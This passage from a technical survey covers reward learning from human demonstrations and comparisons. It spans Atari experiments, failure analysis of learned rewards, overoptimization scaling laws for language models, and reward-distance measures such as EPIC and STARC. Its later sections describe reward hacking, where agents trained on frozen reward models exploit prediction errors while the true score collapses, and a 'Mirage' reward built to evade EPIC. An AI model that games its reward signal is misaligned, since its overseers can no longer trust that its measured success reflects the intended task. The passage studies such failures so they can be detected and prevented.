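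- J_n is the same error over n steps. It adds up n actual rewards before relying on an estimate, which carries the value of a reward back along the recording more quickly.
- J_E is a margin loss, which pushes the expert's action above all the others.
- J_L2 is the usual L2 penalty on large network weights.

The margin loss makes the network imitate. If the expert took action a_E in state s, then

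J_E(Q) = max_a [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where l is zero for the expert's action and a fixed margin for any other. Suppose the margin is 1, the expert jumped, and the network gives jumping a Q-value of 2.0, going left 1.5 and going right 0.4. With the margin added, the three numbers are 2.0, 2.5 and 1.4, so the loss is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. Training raises the value of jumping and lowers that of going left until they are at least 1 apart, and then the loss is zero.

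Neither the margin loss nor the Bellman errors would be enough alone. A recording shows only one action in each state, so the data can't correct the network's initial guesses about the values of the others. Because the Bellman equation takes a maximum over all actions, it selects guesses that are too high and passes them back to earlier states. The margin loss prevents this by keeping the values of untried actions below the value of the expert's action. But it only orders the actions within each state. Without the Bellman terms, the values of successive states would be unrelated, and reinforcement learning would have no sensible values to improve on. Performance fell when Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss or the n-step loss in Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert.

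(The formula corrects only the worst offender at a time. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a stricter version that averages over every action that comes too close to the expert's. It did considerably better on block-building tasks with many possible actions and rare rewards.)

Training draws a step from the buffer more often if the network's estimate for it was far off, and steps from demonstrations get extra priority. The share of demonstration steps in the training samples therefore changes as the agent learns. In Montezuma's Revenge it rose over time, as the agent reached new screens where the demonstrations became useful.

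Hester and colleagues tested the system on 42 games, with the true score as the reward. Over the first million steps, it outscored the same kind of agent trained without demonstrations in 41 games. It eventually outscored the best demonstration in 14. Pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in all 42.

### The training protocol

Ibarz and colleagues kept this system and replaced the score with a reward model. Their protocol has 14 steps:

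1. An expert records demonstrations.
2. The policy trains on them for 20,000 batches.
3. The policy plays, and the program stores the result.
4. The program draws pairs of clips from this early play at random.
5. An annotator compares 500 pairs.
6. In some experiments, the program adds pairs that it labels itself, using the demonstrations.
7. The reward model trains on all these comparisons.
8. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
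9. The main loop begins.
10. The policy plays and learns for 100,000 steps, with rewards from the reward model.
11. The program draws new pairs of clips from this play.
12. The annotator compares them.
13. The reward model trains on all comparisons so far.
14. The program returns to step 10 until it has completed 500 rounds, or 50 million steps.

The policy trains on the demonstrations twice, once before the reward model is trained and once after. The reward model learns from the annotator's judgments of the policy's clips, so the policy must first imitate the expert well enough to produce clips worth judging. During this first round, the untrained reward model outputs small random numbers, so the policy learns mainly from the margin loss and the Bellman terms add little more than noise. After step 7 the predicted rewards are informative, and the second round can give the network reasonable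 Q-values for the expert's play.

The labels in step 6 require no human time. The 500 pairs from early play contain 1,000 clips. The program pairs each clip with a random one from the demonstrations and records that the demonstration is better, which gives 1,000 extra comparisons. This resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier also learns to tell the expert from the agent, except that here the annotator's answers can later outweigh the expert's example. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that labelling clips this way assumes human play is always preferable to the agent's. That assumption is safest at the start, when the agent is weak. The program makes no such labels later, but the early ones remain in the training data.

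Deep Q-learning reuses old experience, so stored rewards would become outdated as the reward model changed. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this by using the current reward model to compute rewards each time training drew a batch of steps from the buffer, instead of storing them.

### What the annotator sees, and what it costs

The clips are again 25 steps long, or about 1.7 seconds. The reward model is a single network with the same design as each of the three used in 2017. Its input is the last four screens but not the action, and adding the action did not improve performance. Pixel noise and a penalty on large predicted rewards supplement the earlier safeguards against overfitting. The model is also trained on every comparison so far, not only the latest 3,000.

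As in 2017, the agent receives neither the score nor any signal that a game has ended, so play looks like one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, the synthetic oracle counts the end of a game as a penalty.

Ibarz and colleagues tried four amounts of feedback. At 750 comparisons an hour, they work out as follows:

| Comparisons | Made before the main loop | Automatic pairs, if used | Steps the annotator sees, at most | Share of all steps | Hours of work |
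|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,800 | 500 | 1,000 | 340,000 | 0.68% | 9.1 |
| 3,400 | 250 | 500 | 170,000 | 0.34% | 4.5 |
| 1,700 | 125 | 250 | 85,000 | 0.17% | 2.3 |
| 1,133 | 83 | 167 | 56,650 | 0.11% | 1.5 |

The demonstrations took less human time. They were the ones Hester and colleagues had used, in which an expert game tester played each title three to nine times. At normal speed, the recordings last from 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

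When people made the comparisons, they worked through a new batch about every six hours, or every 12 rounds of the loop. At that pace, a full run takes about ten days. Most experiments used the synthetic oracle, which answers immediately. Human annotators did about as well as the oracle in most games but clearly worse in three.

### Scores by game

Six of the nine games come from the 2017 work. Ibarz and colleagues left out Space Invaders because they lacked demonstrations for it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because those games are very hard to explore. They compared four ways of training: imitation alone, comparisons alone, both together, and both together with automatic labels. The table gives approximate scores for the full 6,800 comparisons by the oracle. The imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues. The last column is also based on their scores, for an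 agent that had demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Demonstrations, average (best) | Imitation alone | Comparisons alone | Both, with automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 (19,844) | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 (79) | 3.5 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 (803) | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 (99,320) | 5,903 | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
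| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 (34,900) | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 (0) | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 (74,456) | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 (99,450) | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 (101,120) | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Imitation alone did very badly in most games. In Breakout and Pong, it was hardly better than random play, which scores 1.7 and −20.7 respectively, according to the reference values in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). Hester and colleagues found that in most games the network could not predict all of the expert's actions even in the recordings it had trained on. They suggest that people may use information missing from the network's input.

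Ibarz and colleagues give several counts of the games in which the new method beat imitation. In the main results, demonstrations plus comparisons do better in eight of the nine games, all except Private Eye, and in six they do better under every condition. In the abstract, the count is seven, which the authors link in the discussion to runs with only about 1,000 comparisons. These counts probably refer to different sets of runs. The method can fall short of imitation in a game under one condition, such as human annotators or fewer demonstrations, and still beat it with 1,000 answers from the oracle. With automatic labels and the full number of comparisons, the table above shows a higher score than imitation in all nine games, including Private Eye.

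Whether the agents were "superhuman" also depends on which human they are compared with. Ibarz and colleagues use the word for Pong and Enduro, where the agents outplayed the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* counts three games, adding Breakout, where the average of 85 is above the best demonstration of 79. (It also gives the number of comparisons as 3,400, but those scores come from runs with 6,800.) Perhaps Ibarz and colleagues left Breakout out because its scores varied so much between runs. The human reference scores commonly used for Atari are lower than the demonstrator's in several games, for example 30.5 in Breakout, 30,826 in Hero and 13,455 in Q\*bert. The agent beat the reference scores in those three games, but in Q\*bert it scored far below the demonstrator, a game tester who averaged 89,210.

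### Where the demonstrations made the difference

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that had only comparisons made no progress. Hester and colleagues' agent without demonstrations also did poorly, averaging 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye, even though it saw the true score at every step. The comparisons did not cause the failure, because an agent cannot learn from a reward it never finds, whether the reward comes from the game or from a model.

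Rare rewards also waste the annotator's time. If neither clip contains any points, the oracle labels the pair a tie, and from a long series of ties the reward model learns only that everything so far is equally good. Demonstrations get the agent to parts of the game where clips differ. This explains why the four games that gained most from demonstrations (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert) also gained most from extra comparisons, provided the agent had the demonstrations. Without them, extra comparisons did not help on Hero.

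Demonstrations can save a lot of human time. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the smallest number of comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. The first agent required about three hours of human work, including 84 minutes of play, and the second required about nine. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They also put all nine games on a common scale, from 0 for random play to 1 for the best result in any setup. On this scale, agents with demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons scored higher in their worst game than agents with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations did in their median game.

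A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, improved performance significantly, and half did about as well as the full set. One reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues asked whether annotators would do better to record more demonstrations instead of comparing clips. The early plateau suggests that they would not, at least when demonstrations are used this way, but nobody tested this directly by replacing nine hours of comparisons with nine hours of play.

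In Private Eye, unusually, imitation alone worked well, perhaps because the expert played much the same way every time (all five demonstrations scored between 70,375 and 74,456). Adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also generated labels automatically. This was probably because most pairs of clips contained no reward, so the reward model had little to learn from, and reinforcement learning on its poor predictions pulled the policy away from a good copy of the expert. The automatic labels gave the reward model 1,000 pairs with a clear winner, and they also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

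### Where they did harm

In Enduro, the expert averaged 641 points, and agents trained on comparisons alone reached 1,600. Adding demonstrations lowered this to 1,200. The margin loss keeps favoring the expert's actions over all others throughout training, even after the agent has found better ones. Hester and colleagues' results show the same effect in agents trained on the true score, with demonstrations lowering the Enduro result from about 2,200 to 1,930.

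*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* blames the margin loss more generally for agents that stay well below the demonstrator. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing the loss out as the agent improved. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in those two games the agent still needed the expert's example late in training. Neither keeping the loss nor phasing it out is therefore a safe choice for a designer who doesn't know in advance which kind of task it is.

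In Breakout, it can be wrong to assume that the expert always plays better. Good players dig a tunnel through the side of the wall, so that the ball bounces around behind it and clears many bricks by itself. The expert never did this in the recordings. Labels that automatically favoured the expert's clips lowered the agent's score, but score comparisons in this game are uncertain because results depended heavily on whether a run discovered the tunnel.

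### Why the submarine never came up

Seaquest was the clearest failure. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. An agent trained with demonstrations and comparisons scored 500 points because it never learned to surface, while one trained with demonstrations and the true score reached 12,400.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to their experimental design, which gave only a small penalty when a game ended. An agent that stays underwater can shoot more enemies in the time it would have spent surfacing, and those points outweigh the penalty. When the agent loses the submarine, a new game begins and it continues shooting.

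The other cause is that a comparison doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface earns far more than shooting an enemy, but the oracle only reports which clip is better. It gives the same answer for 10 points against 11 as for 10 against 100. To learn that the second gap is bigger, the reward model needs other comparisons, involving clips that fall in between. The true score gives the size of each reward directly. Hester and colleagues considered that size important enough to change how their agents processed rewards. Earlier agents had capped every reward at 1, so in Private Eye an action worth 25,000 points counted the same as one worth 10.

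### Against the true score and against 2017

Agents trained on the true score did better in seven of the nine games, scoring three times as much in Hero and 25 times as much in Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues object that the comparison is unfair because their agents got feedback on less than 1% of their steps. They write that an agent that saw the true score that rarely would do very badly, though they give no figures. One reviewer argued that an oracle that answers from the true score may simply help the agent rebuild that score, in which case training on the score itself is the right standard.

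The two exceptions are Private Eye, with 52,000 points against 42,500, and Pong, with 19 against 11. They are weak evidence that a learned reward can be better than the real one, because the two groups used somewhat different settings and, in Pong, the demonstrations lowered the score of Hester and colleagues' agent, which scored 17 without them.

Comparing the runs without demonstrations with those of 2017 shows how much depends on the reinforcement learning algorithm:

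| Game | 2018, 3,400 comparisons | 2018, 6,800 comparisons | 2017, 5,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

All these agents learned from the same kind of oracle. Deep Q-learning was far better than the 2017 policy gradient method in Enduro and clearly worse in BeamRider and Q\*bert. In those two games it also did worse with twice as many comparisons. Demonstrations raised deep Q-learning's score in Q\*bert from 5,800 to 14,000, but the 2017 method had reached 13,000 without any, so their benefit looks smaller when compared with that method. In BeamRider, the 2017 method had done more than twice as well as the combined method. The strongest evidence for combining demonstrations and comparisons comes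 from the three games that the 2017 work did not attempt.

### What they tried without success

Ibarz and colleagues published a list of ideas that failed, which is useful to anyone who wants to improve on their system:

| Idea | Result |
|---|---|
| Predicting the whole distribution of future reward instead of its average, to make training less sensitive to the scale of the rewards | Training became unstable |
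| Sharing layers between the policy and the reward model, or copying them from one to the other, since both have to learn to see | Training became unstable |
| Starting the reward model with layers trained on photographs, or with fixed random layers | A slight gain in a few games |
| Letting the reward model also learn from unlabelled screens | Little gain and more instability |
| Asking the annotator to compare two clips from the demonstrations | No change |
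| Adding noise and stronger regularisation, so that the agent would tolerate small differences between the recordings and its own screens | Significantly worse scores |

They tried the last idea because the black rectangle over the score was accidentally in a slightly different place in the demonstrations than in the agent's own play. The difference has nothing to do with the game, but it reduced the scores to zero in the games that depend most on demonstrations.

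Training the reward model first and then freezing it while the agent trained did not prevent problems either. In three games, agents learned to collect predicted reward through behaviour that lost points.

### The scores in retrospect

Atari agents have improved a great deal since these 2018 results. In Breakout, the combined method scored 85, and an agent trained on the true score reached 310. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) lists Breakout scores of 790 for Agent57 and 864 for MuZero, two agents from 2020 that were also trained on the game's score. Within a year of the 2018 results, a method that learns from a few ranked recordings outscored the combined method in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest.

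Exploration now depends less on an expert. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent called Wayfarer that teaches itself skills, such as crossing a room, and then learns when to use them. It had the true score but no demonstrations. On ten of the hardest games, it achieved the best results of any agent that learns from a single stream of play, with its largest gains in games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Because the skills come from the structure of the game and need no reward, a method like this could in principle also supply the varied clips for which Ibarz and colleagues needed an expert.

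The order of training, with imitation first and comparisons afterwards, has lasted better than the scores, and it now has some theory behind it. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that learns from n demonstrations and then from T rounds of comparisons. They bound its regret, which is the total amount by which the policies it tries fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the bound is

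√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n γ_min)

where γ_min is the smallest probability with which the expert visits any state that it visits at all. For a fixed T, the regret goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. It does so slowly at first. With 1,000 comparisons, the factor √log(1 + T/n) is 2.1 for 10 demonstrations, 0.83 for 1,000 and 0.10 for 100,000. The Atari experiments had at most nine demonstrations of each game and thousands of comparisons, so the bound does not explain why a single recorded game helped so much there.

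Their algorithm, BRIDGE, uses the demonstrations to rule out policies that behave too differently from the one learned by imitation, and draws its comparisons from the rest. In simulated control tasks it had lower regret than imitation or comparisons alone. The proof assumes that the expert is optimal. In Enduro, agents trained without the demonstrations scored highest, so the same restriction could rule out the best policies.

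## 2017–2026: how learned rewards fail and how the failures are detected

An agent trained on a learned reward can play badly for several reasons, and a low score doesn't show which. Ibarz and colleagues considered four: the reward model may fit the comparisons poorly, the agent may fail to maximise the predicted reward, human annotators may pick the wrong clip by mistake, or they may want something that the game's score does not reward. The synthetic oracle's answers are always based on the game's score, so runs that use it can fail only because of the reward model or the agent.

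### Does the reward model fit?

Ibarz and colleagues froze a trained agent and its reward model, then plotted predicted against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two rewards differ only in scale and by a constant, all the points lie on a straight line. With reward models trained on the oracle's answers, the points for most games lay reasonably close to a line, especially over 1,000 steps. With human answers, the Q\*bert reward model could not distinguish covering one tile from covering two over 25 steps, but its predictions agreed well with the score over 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from the oracle followed the score, but the one learned from people did not.

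These plots probably make the method look better than it is. The oracle's plots come from the most successful run of each game, and they cover only situations that a trained agent visits.

The loss on the comparisons is harder to interpret, because a tie adds at least log 2 ≈ 0.693 to it however good the reward model is. If 80% of the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.55. Ibarz and colleagues therefore compared the loss in each game with its lower bound for that game. The loss was close to the bound in BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and 50–100% above it in Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest. In Enduro it was more than four times the bound, but the agent still played well.

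Enduro awards points continuously, at a rate that depends on the car's speed. Two almost identical clips can differ by one point, and the oracle still labels one as preferred. The reward model could not predict these differences, but it learned the events that matter, such as crashes. A high loss can therefore be harmless. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye had losses close to their bounds and still produced two of the worst failures described below, so a low loss can be misleading.

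### Wrong answers and different goals

Human annotators gave the wrong answer 5–10% of the time, while the training loss allows for 5%. To measure the effect of such errors, Ibarz and colleagues made the oracle give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates like those of the annotators had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, perhaps because so few clips from that game contain any reward that a handful of wrong answers can outweigh the right ones.

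Labelling mistakes explain only part of the difference between people and the oracle. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator marked down clips in which the player died, although the game takes away no points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. A restart after a lost ball offers an easy hit, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball. The agent had learned what the annotators rewarded, so more careful labelling of the same kind would not have helped.

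In 2018, BeamRider was the only game in which human answers led to higher scores than the oracle's, probably because the annotators' preferences shaped the reward helpfully, as in Enduro in 2017. The annotators also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to head somewhere new. This created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

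### Feedback that depends on the current policy

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that human feedback is useful, but that programs misinterpret it when they treat it as a fixed reward. Ibarz and colleagues cite the paper as arguing that people are bad at shaping rewards, which is a harsher judgment of people than the paper makes.

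In their experiment, online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). The dog's behaviour followed a script. In the first two rounds, one group saw a dog that walked straight through the forbidden cells, another saw a dog that took a safe detour, and a third saw a dog that took the best route. In the last round, every dog took the detour. The table shows the feedback for its first step:

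| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Through the forbidden cells | 9.8 | 24 |
| Safe detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best route | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was the same each time, but people praised it when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards, but fatigue could also have explained their observations.

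MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state under the current policy:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. If the agent always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1 and deserves praise. Once the agent has learned to take the best action, the middle one's advantage is 2 − 3 = −1. The best action's advantage falls to zero as the agent learns to take it consistently, which fits the observation that trainers gradually stop giving feedback.

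Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback to change the policy directly. Praise makes an action more likely and criticism less likely. A small wheeled robot learned five behaviours this way, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only three of them. In one test, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both in view, the TAMER robot correctly stayed and got a single reward. That was less than it had predicted, so its estimate for staying fell below its estimate for moving forward, and it moved forward. With COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. But the trainer was one of the researchers, so the test doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

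This may also explain the reward pits. When an annotator prefers a clip because the agent is trying a new direction, they mean that this is progress for now. The reward model's input is only four screens, with no information about the policy, so it assigns those screens a lasting value. The 2018 system also kept every old answer in its training data.

### What happened when the labels stopped

Ibarz and colleagues next took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though the frozen model had already learned from thousands of comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the score collapsed.

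One cause was imprecise timing, since a learned reward matches the true one only roughly over a few steps. For example, if the model predicts a high reward just before the player picks up an object, an agent could collect that reward repeatedly without picking anything up.

During normal training, annotators stop such behaviour early. Once it becomes common, clips of it appear in the comparisons, the annotator ranks them lower, and the predicted reward falls. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, although in normal training scores sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. The published curves show one run for each of the three games, which is enough to show that the failure happens but not to estimate how often.

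The frozen reward models of 2018 had learned from all of a successful run, unlike the 2017 models trained only on early clips. But a new agent can still reach situations that the old agent never visited, or that it left before any annotator saw them.

### Training new agents on old rewards

Online labels therefore protect the agent, but they don't guarantee that the final reward model describes the task. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that if new agents can't learn from a reward model, the method has learned a policy and not a reward function. They tested this on the simulated half-cheetah, with 2,000 synthetic comparisons per run. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They then trained five new agents on each frozen reward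 model.

The original agents did better with more training, but the new agents did worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that a skilled agent soon produces almost nothing but good clips, so the comparisons contain little about how to get from bad movement, where a new agent starts, to good movement. They did not see the same effect in a small grid world.

In another grid world, an agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms. Comparisons rarely showed the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes predicted very high rewards there. Some new agents sought these rewards and earned almost nothing. When an ensemble of five networks averaged their predictions, every new agent did at least as well as the original one, because the networks' errors in unfamiliar states partly cancelled. The ensemble hardly changed the original agent's performance, so only training new agents revealed the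 benefit. McKinney and colleagues' result suggests that Ibarz and colleagues might have made their frozen models safer by keeping the ensemble they dropped, though nobody has shown this for Atari.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports better results for a method that corrects a flawed reward function. New agents trained on the repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, blood glucose management and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when agents trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training new agents for about as long as those used in the repair. This is workable, but it means the repaired reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

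### How much optimisation is too much?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this limit for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they called the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

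They used two ways of optimising. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, while best-of-n sampling produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the resulting answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score, measured from its starting point, closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

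reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value about 2.7 times as far out. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

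Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but it did not exploit the reward model more. Penalising the language model for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this may depend on the settings.

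Random errors in the reward model would not produce a peak like this. Suppose the predicted score is the sum of the true score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any predicted gain is then real, so the true score rises more slowly than predicted but never falls. The observed fall requires a different kind of error, such as the large overestimates that the frozen Atari models made in unusual cases.

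The gold score comes from a model, so the experiment measures the gap between two models and only indirectly the gap between a model and people. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, which matters most for the budget, but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they found no explicit law for its effect. Methods that skip the reward model and train a language model directly on comparisons also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4 judging the answers.

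### Good predictions for the wrong reason

A small average error gives little assurance that a reward model is safe to optimise, because optimisation favours behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose a reward model is exact except in one situation, where its prediction is 10 too high, and this situation makes up one step in 1,000 of the test data. The average error is only 0.01, but an agent that learns to stay in that situation receives 10 too much reward at every step.

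*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found this kind of flaw by examining how a reward model used its input. In a small grid world, the agent earned a reward for reaching a coloured goal block, and the learned reward matched the true one in training. A map of the pixels that influenced the model's output suggested that it predicted reward whenever the goal block was missing from the screen, as it was when the agent stood on it. When the researchers deleted the block, the model predicted the full reward. In a world with an object that destroys the goal, an agent trained on this learned reward would head for that object and earn no true reward.

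Such inspection is possible when the researcher can guess what to look for. A more general check is to compare the learned reward function with the true one. The difference between their values is not a useful measure, because doubling every reward or adding potential shaping can make it large without changing the best policy.

### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both changes. They call it EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes any shaping:

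C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently at random, and A is a random action. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The two-state world from the section on the first algorithms, with its original and shaped rewards, shows how this works. With γ = 0.9 and both states equally likely, EPIC gives:

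| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | −1 | −0.45 |
| A to B | 0 | −10 | 0.45 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 1 | 10 | −0.45 |

For example, under the shaped reward, the average is 5.5 for moves that start in B, −5.5 for moves that start in A, and 0 over all moves. The standard form of the reward for moving from A to B is therefore −10 + 0.9 × 5.5 + 5.5 − 0 = 0.45. The two rewards have identical standard forms, so the EPIC distance between them is zero, whereas the distance computed from the raw numbers would have been 0.34.

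Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the damage. If an agent follows the optimal policy for the learned reward, its loss under the true reward R is at most

16K ‖R‖ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards and K is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound is loose. In the two-state world, K is 4, so even a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 6.4 times ‖R‖.

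They tested EPIC in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). The table gives two distances from the true reward, one measured on random play and one on a mixture of random and expert play, along with the true returns of new agents trained on each reward (higher is better):

| Reward | Distance, random play | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
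|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents could not learn from the same rewards, even in that maze. This weakens Fu and colleagues' evidence that AIRL's state-only rewards transfer, at least beyond their own implementation and settings.

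The researchers designed the Mirage reward to defeat their own measure, EPIC. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random play rarely reaches that spot and expert play almost never does, so the EPIC distance is tiny when computed on either one. The problem showed up only when they used a mixture of the two. EPIC compares rewards without training an agent, but someone still has to guess which situations a future agent will reach.

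### Measures that use the environment

EPIC draws states at random, so it includes impossible moves, such as a jump across the maze. Gleave and colleagues see this as useful because an impossible move may become possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a reward model is not trained on such moves and makes inaccurate predictions for them. The paper's measure, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities to stay closer to realistic moves, though it can still include some impossible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses a related problem, comparing rewards when the data cover few of the possible transitions.

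Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) made a more basic objection in *STARC*, that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards, which may have little to do with how much policies differ in return. In the two-state world, shaping makes the typical reward ten times larger and the bound ten times weaker, although the difference in return between a good and a bad policy stays the same. *STARC* instead measures losses relative to the gap in return between the best and the worst policy.

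One of their STARC measures replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

for a fixed policy π, such as acting at random. This is the advantage of the action, the same quantity that MacGlashan and colleagues used to describe human feedback. In the two-state world it gives −0.45 and 0.45 again. When moves have random results, it also ignores changes to the reward that average out over the possible next states, which EPIC does not.

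After rescaling, the STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss, and that a large distance guarantees that some choice between policies would lead to a large loss. No measure can give the second guarantee for every environment at once, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC can give it because it applies to one environment at a time.

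In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random worlds with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. Distances estimated from samples are less exact. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked five reward functions in the expected order, so they are more useful for choosing between reward models than for certifying one.

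### When nobody knows the true reward

All these measures need a true reward for comparison, which exists in benchmarks but not in the tasks for which people want to learn rewards. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) needs only human comparisons of trajectories. Let P be the number of pairs that the reward function ranks as the person does and Q the number that it ranks the other way. X₀ counts the pairs that are tied only according to the reward function, and Y₀ those tied only according to the person. Then

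TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

With eight agreements, two disagreements and no ties, TAC is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

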